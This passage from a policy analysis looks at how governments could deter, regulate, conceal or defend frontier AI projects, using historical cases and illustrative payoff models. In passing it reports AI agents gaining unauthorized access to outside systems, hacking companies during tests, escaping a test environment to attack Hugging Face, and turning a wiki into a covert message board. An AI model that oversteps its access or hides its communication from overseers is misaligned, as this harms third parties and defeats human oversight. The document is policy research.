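| Disowning | No change | Worse | Worse | Mixed | Better in small disputes, worse in large ones | Evidence from limited wars; reasoning for AI |
| Defending | No change | Better | Worse | No change | Mixed | One AI dispute; mostly reasoning |

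### Regulation

A law can require labs to report large training runs, give an agency the power to halt them, and produce incident reports that the government can share with a foreign victim. A government that only has to regulate can also keep most of the benefits of its AI industry, so it has a reason to comply when threatened with sabotage. The threat would give it little reason to halt AI development if, as Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue in a passage quoted by AI Frontiers, a state that halts loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

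The case against regulation is that it may hide weak enforcement. Even under a well-enforced law, a lab can approach a dangerous capability through small steps that are each legal. MIRI calls this "salami slicing" and points out that AI systems speed up AI research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line.

A fixed limit also weakens with time. Suppose a law caps the computing power used in a training run, and each year better algorithms triple what a lab can do with the same amount. After two years, a run at the limit would achieve what initially took nine times as much computing power. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that progress in hardware and algorithms will make any deterrence regime temporary. To keep reassuring its rivals, the host would have to tighten the cap regularly, giving its labs a new reason to object each time.

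The export-control reforms of the 1980s were substantive, but neither host government was in a race with its accuser. We therefore have to rely on reasoning to predict that regulation would reassure an AI rival. The ratings for regulation apply only if foreign officials can check that the host is enforcing it, and our prediction is about regulation that can be checked in this way.

### Takeover

When a government takes over its AI firms, it gains firmer control and the accusing state has one accountable body to deal with, but the takeover can also look like a bid for dominance. If the government merges several labs, rivals have fewer projects to watch, although state projects are usually more secretive. The government also finds it harder to excuse an accident as a company's mistake.

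The government may also take over its labs when its officials are least cautious. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI had been developed. Participants who thought the AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exercise is weak evidence of what real officials would do, and an aggressive response need not include a takeover. But if a government seized its labs because it believed the winner would take everything, its rivals would have good reason to fear it.

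### Concealment, disowning and *Secret Wars*

Secrecy can prevent a war from spreading. *Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) studies how powerful states secretly take part in foreign wars, including the Korean War. By early 1952, American intelligence had concluded that Soviet pilots were fighting the United Nations' air forces over North Korea. The CIA estimated that up to 30,000 Russians were involved, with more than 150 aircraft flying daily missions. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reports that the US government kept the Soviet role secret for about half a century.

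Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were shooting down American planes, it might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union. By intervening in secret, the Soviet Union also signaled that it cared about the outcome but did not want a wider war. An official denial can therefore be useful even when the other government knows it is false, because leaders face less pressure over an act they know about privately than over one that has been publicly acknowledged.

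The evidence for Carson's theory is fairly strong for the wars he studied. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), the political scientist John Schuessler notes that the theory correctly explains 12 of 16 interventions. But Schuessler thinks the theory depends on moderate stakes. The great powers cared enough about these wars to intervene but could tolerate losing them. He would not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

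Jessica Weeks adds in the same roundtable that secrecy is riskier for democratic leaders, who may look weak while the secret is kept and dishonest if it leaks. Leaks are also more likely now than in 1952, because private investigators have satellite images and social media. Winter-Levy notes that Carson says little about cyber operations or nonstate actors, the two areas closest to an AI firm's conduct.

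Carson's argument could apply to an AI accident. Suppose an American lab's AI agents disrupted a Chinese port's computers. The US government could privately explain what happened and help repair the damage, while publicly calling it a company's mistake. Unlike the denial in Korea, that statement might be true. If the Chinese government chose not to publicize the details, both leaders would face less pressure to escalate.

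Carson's argument gives much less support to hiding an AI project from a rival. In his cases, the rival usually detected the intervention, and secrecy reduced tension because both governments knew roughly what was happening and kept it from the public. A rival that doesn't know about a secret data center can't take its secrecy as a sign of restraint. If it finds the data center later, it may wonder how many others there are.

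MIRI thinks uncertainty about AI could make states cautious, but could also lead them to assume the worst and take preemptive risks. The 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrates the second possibility. The United States invaded partly because it believed Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons, and his long record of deceiving inspectors made his denials hard to believe. Inspectors later found no stockpiles.

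Disowning a firm carries another risk when the stakes are high. A government that says it doesn't control a lab implies that threats against the government won't stop the lab, so the accuser may conclude that it has to disable the data center itself. Disowning a lab is therefore more likely to invite an attack than to prevent one if the lab is pursuing superintelligence, because a rival can't accept losing that race. This is an inference, based partly on Schuessler's point about stakes, since no government has yet disowned such a project.

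### Defending

A host government that promises to retaliate can make an accuser check its evidence before acting. This is valuable because most warnings about secret AI projects could be false, and an accuser that expected no response might attack harmless data centers. Defending the firm also shows that the government is the party to negotiate with.

The danger is a cycle of retaliation. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models a single encounter between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give them the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The paper then adds complications such as repeated encounters and powerful new weapons.

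A hypothetical example shows how the gain from sabotage and the chance of another round affect cooperation. Suppose each country gets 10 units per round if both cooperate and 4 if both sabotage, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 12. In a single round, each does better to sabotage. If the game may continue, and any sabotage ends cooperation for good, cooperating is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least 25%. Now suppose a successful surprise would give one side a decisive lead worth 40 units instead of 12. Cooperation then requires a chance of at least about 83%. The threat of retaliation can therefore prevent sabotage for years and still fail near the end of a race, when each side expects the next move to settle the outcome.

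Sabotage does not always lead to war, though. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The result was stable. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped, so the sabotage had not deterred them from pursuing superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in a game do not risk being killed.

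The only recent AI case is China's defense of its companies in the distillation dispute. That dispute was commercial, so it offers little guidance on how governments would respond to threats to data centers.

### From accusation to takeover

A government may use several of these reactions in turn. Suppose China suspects that an American lab is using AI to automate its research, and that the US government secretly backs the work as a bid for dominance. China would lose 1,000 units if the bid succeeded. Its expected gain from striking now is 1,000 units times the chance that the bid is real, times the chance that waiting would make it too late to stop. China strikes if this exceeds its expected loss from American retaliation. The numbers in the table are invented, and a strike always works except in the last row, where it has a 50% chance of working.

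| Stage | Chance that the bid is real | Chance that waiting is too late | Gain from striking now | Expected cost of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China accuses the United States | 40% | 10% | 40 | 200 |
| The US government denies backing the lab | 39% | 15% | 59 | 200 |
| China discovers that the denial was false | 80% | 20% | 160 | 200 |
| The US government announces a takeover | 90% | 40% | 360 | 300 |
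| The government has moved the project to protected sites | 90% | 40% | 180 | 500 |

The denial hardly changes China's estimate, but the lab keeps working while the governments argue, leaving China less time. When China discovers official support for the lab, it becomes much more suspicious but still slightly prefers to wait. If the exposed lie lost the United States its allies' sympathy and reduced the expected harm from retaliation to 150, China would strike at this stage.

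The takeover makes an attack worthwhile for China, even though China would suffer more from retaliation. China was already fairly sure that the bid was real, so its suspicion rises only a little. Mainly, it now expects the US government to guard the data centers and remove the lab's work from public view, so if China does not attack now, it may never be able to.

Israel's attack on Osirak is evidence that governments think this way. The Israeli government said that the reactor would soon have contained fuel, and that bombing it then could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

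Once the project is in protected sites, China no longer gains by striking, but it has also lost most of its power to stop a bid for superintelligence. The two countries may avoid war for a while, but deterrence has failed to enforce the limit.

Researchers disagree about whether states should protect their AI projects in this way. AI Frontiers warns that a state that hardens its projects and rejects transparency would confirm its rivals' fears. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War. The Cold War example suggests that protection could discourage attacks once it is in place but encourage them while it is being built.

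The Cold War comparison also has a weakness, because a protected AI lab may contain the project that the other side wants to stop. Missile submarines protected each side's ability to retaliate, which the other side could tolerate. Protecting the power grid, hospitals and ordinary AI services seems safer, since it lets a country survive an attack without helping it to dominate anyone.

The US government could have made the sequence less dangerous at several points. If it had admitted its support at the start, China would have had more time to negotiate. If it had invited inspectors to stay during the takeover, China might have put the chance of a real bid at 60% and the chance that waiting was too late at 10%, which would have reduced its gain from striking from 360 units to 60. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes emphasizing mutual restraint,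 assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

The example assumes that China fears only American dominance. If China mainly feared that the lab would lose control of its AI, a more careful government's takeover of the lab could reduce China's gain from striking.

### More than two powers

Most work on MAIM considers only the United States and China, but other states may also feel threatened. Delaney suggests that Russia may have a stronger motive than China to attack American AI projects, because it can't compete with them. AI Frontiers also argues that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An arrangement that satisfies China could therefore leave the United States exposed to attack by a more desperate state.

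Accusers may also make incompatible demands. China might demand that the US government grant it access to American labs, while Japan demands that the labs protect their models from Chinese spies.

Even when the accusers' demands agree, the host government needs assurance from every accuser that it won't be punished if it complies. If three states each have an independent 10% chance of punishing a host that has complied, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. In the model of the host government's choice, a 30% chance of unjustified punishment made regulation almost worthless to the host.

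Quiet settlements also become harder to reach. Carson points out in Goddard's roundtable that escalation depends on third parties as well as the two opponents. The United States and the Soviet Union could keep the air war over Korea secret partly because few others had both the evidence and a reason to publish it. If an AI agent broke into networks in ten countries, any of their governments could expose the incident.

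Threats are less likely to work against a government that can't control the firms on its territory, but it may also be less able to retaliate, so an accuser could find it easier to bomb a data center there than to negotiate. Labs may also prefer to work in countries that supervise them loosely. The accuser might do better to press the government where the lab has its headquarters or the one that controls its chip supply, as the United States did with its rule on overseas data centers.

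When a project is spread over several states, the chance of stopping it depends on whether it needs every site. Suppose three host governments each have an 80% chance of shutting down the part on their territory. If the project needs all three sites, one shutdown is enough, and the chance of stopping it is 99%. If the lab can continue at any remaining site, all three governments have to act, and the chance falls to 51%. Distributed training, which splits one model's training among distant data centers, could move projects toward the second case, and it would also let each government blame the others.

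The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, tries to solve several of these problems with an international organization. Member states would move most of the computing power used for frontier AI to a few closely monitored sites. The organization would develop AI there, and its members would share the benefits. This would provide the control that comes with a takeover without giving the project to one country.

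Members could also switch off the computers by a vote, with a threshold of perhaps 30%. Suppose there are ten members, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that a harmless project is dangerous. If any member could halt the work alone, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 65%. If three had to agree, it would be 7%. If each member had a 60% chance of recognizing a real danger, at least three would still do so about 99% of the time. These figures assume that members judge independently, but allies that share intelligence are likely to make the same mistakes.

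The strategy would also let a state attack the sites by itself in an extreme case, as a safeguard against someone capturing the organization. The sites would be far from cities to limit casualties. Letting one state attack alone brings back the danger the vote was meant to reduce, since a frightened government could still act on a false alarm.

The largest obstacle is getting the United States and China to join, because they would have to give up much of their advantage over everyone else. Under the strategy, France, Britain and other European countries could press them by announcing in advance what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene. If the pressure failed, the United States would face more accusers, including two nuclear-armed allies.

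## How can an accusing state encourage regulation rather than hiding or denial?

More accusers can put more pressure on a host government, but it may respond by hiding a project or denying that it knew about it rather than regulating it. Accusing states can influence that choice through what they demand, how they treat incidents the host reports, and what they offer in return.

### Demanding reasonable care

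An accusing state could agree with the host government on how the host should supervise its labs, and punish the host only if it falls short. In the model of the host government's choice, this due diligence standard raised the payoff for regulating from 55 units to 70 without a larger threat.

No country with frontier labs could easily meet a demand for a perfect record. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May. OpenAI admitted that its agents had turned a German wiki into a covert message board.

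Governments already apply a standard of care to money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, judges countries by their laws and enforcement instead of punishing them for each criminal who moves money through their banks. In 2018 it placed Pakistan under increased monitoring, which can make foreign banks more cautious. The monitoring ended in October 2022, after Pakistan had completed a list of 34 measures and a team had visited to check. A government may be more willing to tighten its rules if it knows exactly what will end the pressure. However, Pakistan badly needed foreign finance, which gave the task force more influence over it than China and the United States have over each other.

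The main objection is that a host state could write an easy standard and then meet it, because nobody has agreed on what reasonable care means for a frontier lab. California's SB 53, for example, makes labs publish safety frameworks but sets no minimum safety standards for them.

An accusing state could start by asking about a particular incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list questions that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack left open in July. They ask how hard the test environment was to escape, whether earlier incidents should have warned the company, and how long it took to detect the breach and alert those affected. They wanted the answers for American policymakers, but a foreign victim would need them too, to judge whether the lab had been careful and whether the lab's government had been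 paying attention.

### Reducing penalties for prompt reports

Arnold and Llerena also show how little American law requires labs to report. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

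The attack on Hugging Face may not fit any of these categories. It was unclear whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI. The condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI had not designed its test to elicit an attack on a real company. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Even when the laws require a report, it has to contain little more than the date and a short description.

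Arnold and Llerena would require reports of incidents that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt. A company could send a brief notice while it dealt with the problem and give details later. They would also let companies anonymize and combine reports, so that nobody is punished for uncovering a problem.

Aviation offers some evidence that protecting people who report problems encourages reporting. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports. But while a pilot who reports a problem risks losing a license, an AI lab might also reveal commercial secrets or expose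 its government to foreign retaliation.

Anonymous reports would suit near misses better than break-ins, since the victim of a break-in needs to know who got into its network. For a break-in, an accusing state could promise a smaller penalty if the lab or its government reports it quickly. The accusing state would also need a way to receive the report. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict the sharing of information about how companies use their models internally. They recommend sharing selected information with close allies, which would not help a Chinese victim.

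The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. They meant sharing among labs, industry and government, not with a rival state. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

Smaller penalties for reported incidents might make labs less careful, especially if outsiders are likely to discover incidents anyway. In the earlier example, a lab hid an incident because reporting it would cost 20 units, while hiding it carried a 10% chance of losing 50, an average cost of 5. Reducing the penalty for reporting to 4 units would weaken deterrence very little, because the lab's expected cost would fall only from 5 to 4. If the chance of discovery were 60%, hiding would cost 30 units on average, so the lab would already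 report and pay 20. Reducing that penalty to 4 would remove most of the lab's reason to be careful.

A government could also abuse the discount by reporting a deliberate intrusion as an accident just before the victim exposed it. The accuser could limit the discount to reports that include the logs and arrive before the victim notices anything. OpenAI warned Australia about the Medicare breach before Australia had noticed it, but weeks after OpenAI found out.

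### Pairing threats with assurance

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that strong states succeed in only about a third of their attempts at coercion, often because the target expects punishment even if it obeys. He calls this the assurance dilemma, in which a more credible threat can make the promise not to punish less credible.

In the model of the host government's choice, regulating lowers the host's payoff by 30 units and punishment lowers it by 150. Regulating is therefore better for the host than open defiance only if it reduces the chance of punishment by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose an accuser's military buildup raises the chance of punishment for defiance from 40% to 60%, but also makes the host fear attack whatever it does, which raises the chance of punishment after compliance from 10% to 45%. Complying now reduces the chance of punishment by 15 points instead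 of 30, so the host does better to defy the accuser, even though the accuser is stronger.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this reasoning on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents acted as policy advisers in an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over islands administered by Japan, and threatened "active measures" if it refused.

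The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely if the United States accepted it. They also chose a response, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

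Respondents were about 13% less willing to resist when China had kept its agreement with Vietnam. Its restraint made its assurances more believable without making its threats noticeably less so. Military superiority raised the credibility of China's threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered that of its assurance by about 0.2. Overall, it made respondents more willing to give in. But the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat more credible. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a threat is already credible, more power could make the target less willing to give in.

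Americans in the experiment faced a Chinese demand, as they would if China threatened the United States over OpenAI or Anthropic. But the respondents were members of the public, and the demand concerned an ally's uninhabited islands, which are worth much less to the United States than its AI industry. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to think further ahead than the public, and so to care at least as much about assurances. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

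*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* gives a reason not to offer assurances in every dispute. In its model, threats are widely useful because they help a state get a better deal, whereas assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. An accuser might therefore lose bargaining power and gain nothing by reassuring a host that would have complied anyway. This objection is a good one in a dispute like Australia's, but it is weaker when a host expects a rival to attack its data centers sooner or later.

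A limit on AI training has to become stricter as algorithms improve, so a host state that accepts this year's limit may see next year's as proof that concessions invite more demands. The accusing state could reduce that suspicion by agreeing with the host at the start on a schedule for tightening the limit and on what evidence would justify departing from it.

### Did assurance work in Libya?

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Libya let American and British experts remove nuclear equipment, much of which had come from A. Q. Khan's network.

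Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq that year, which had shown what could happen to a defiant ruler. *Who "Won" Libya?*, by the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, gives a broader explanation. The United States and Britain demanded changes to Libya's policies but not Gaddafi's removal. They matched Libyan concessions with rewards, such as an end to sanctions, and they had enough power to make defiance look damaging. Libya's economic problems also made a settlement more attractive to Gaddafi and the officials around him.

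Cebul and colleagues add that before Gaddafi dismantled the nuclear program, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. They contrast this with Iraq, where the United States refused to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons. The contrast supports offering assurances, but Gaddafi was negotiating while American troops occupied Iraq, and we can't tell whether he would have accepted the same promises without that threat.

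In March 2011 Gaddafi's forces were attacking an uprising, and the United States and its allies began bombing them under a UN mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed him in October. A ruler deciding whether to disarm cares about whether he will survive, whatever reason his attackers give. This is true even if, as defenders of the intervention can say, it responded to Gaddafi's treatment of Libyans and had nothing to do with the weapons agreement, which events had overtaken. North Korea's government said at the time that the United States had tricked Libya into disarming before attacking it.

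Assurance probably helped secure the agreement, but it protected Gaddafi for less than eight years. A different American president made the decision to intervene in 2011, which suggests that a host should be wary of a promise that depends on one leader.

A government that regulates its AI labs takes a smaller risk than Gaddafi did when he handed over his nuclear equipment, because it keeps its chips and researchers and can resume training if the accuser breaks its word. The accuser's promise therefore doesn't have to be as reliable. But if the accuser used the pause to get far ahead, resuming training might not restore the government's position.

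### Helping a willing host

If a host government wants to supervise its labs but can't, the accuser may do better to help it than to threaten it. In the model, regulation is worth only 10 units to a weak government whose firms have a 40% chance of committing a punishable violation. If outside help cut that chance to 10%, regulation would be worth 55 units.

Some of the best evidence comes from the former Soviet Union. After it broke up in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons there. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia. The new governments would have found this much harder without money and equipment from abroad. Ukraine's later experience also supports the warning from Libya, since Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and seized Crimea in 2014.

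For AI, help could mean lending experts, paying for independent audits or sharing intelligence about a lab. Even American agencies may need such help. Arnold and Llerena write that states often lack the resources and expertise to handle national security, and suggest that American policymakers could turn to Britain's AI Security Institute for trusted expertise. They add that the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

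Foreign experts, like foreign inspectors, could be spies or saboteurs, so a host might trust experts from a third country more than those from its accuser. A host might also use weakness as an excuse not to act, but offering help makes that excuse harder to maintain.

This approach would matter most in countries that host rented data centers but have few officials who understand what runs in them. The American and Chinese governments have much more capacity, so the obstacle between them is more often unwillingness.

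### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits by November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel. InfoCom pointed out in its report on the agreement (2026) that the White House also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would have to share.

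On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agenda included exchanges on testing advanced models before release and preserving human control, as well as direct reporting of serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and neither government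 has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the announcement as a new position for a president who had opposed regulation. At the summit in Shenzhen, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

The incident channel could be the most useful of these measures, because American officials could use it to explain a lab's accident before the Chinese government drew its own conclusions. But the lab would have to tell American officials promptly, and China would have to answer. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

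Neither government has publicly promised to treat a reported accident more leniently than one it discovers itself, or to leave a rival's labs alone if they respect a limit. The agreements so far give the governments a way to talk but little assurance about what will happen afterward.

### Trading chips for a slower pace

LawAI proposes a stronger incentive. It argues that the United States cannot expect China to slow its AI development while American trade limits keep China behind. Its example is a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to automate AI development.

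If China rejects the ban, it can use AI to search for better algorithms, which might make up for its shortage of chips. If it accepts the ban and the shortage continues, it gives up its best chance of catching up while the United States keeps more computing power. China would therefore do better to refuse. LawAI proposes that the United States offer China equal access to the world's chips in exchange for accepting the ban, and keep its chip restrictions as leverage until then.

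The proposal is right to include assurance in the bargain, since a host state has little reason to regulate its labs if doing so leaves it permanently behind. LawAI cites the Cold War, when the two superpowers agreed to roughly equal nuclear forces. However, the Soviet Union had largely caught up before the first major limits in 1972. The United States was recognizing an equality that already existed, whereas LawAI asks it to give up an advantage.

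Checking compliance would be a bigger problem. Other countries can count chip shipments, but they can't easily see whether a lab is using AI to improve its algorithms. China could receive the chips and continue the banned research in secret, and the United States could not take them back. Delivering the chips in stages would limit the loss. If there were ten shipments and each depended on a successful inspection, China could gain at most one shipment before an inspection caught it cheating.

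The restrictions may also become less useful for bargaining. Bessent said on November 20 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a license, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, so access to the best American chips would remain attractive for now.

American policy is moving away from such a trade. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips three days before the presidents met, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. New restrictions could strengthen the American bargaining position if China believed an agreement would end them. But Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that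 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips. Chinese officials have good reason to conclude that the restrictions would remain even if they accepted a slowdown.

A smaller exchange would require less trust. The United States could, for example, license a fixed amount of overseas computing power for Chinese labs that let independent experts test their models before release. If a lab withdrew from testing, its license would end. Because the chips would be in a third country, the United States could cut off access without recovering them.
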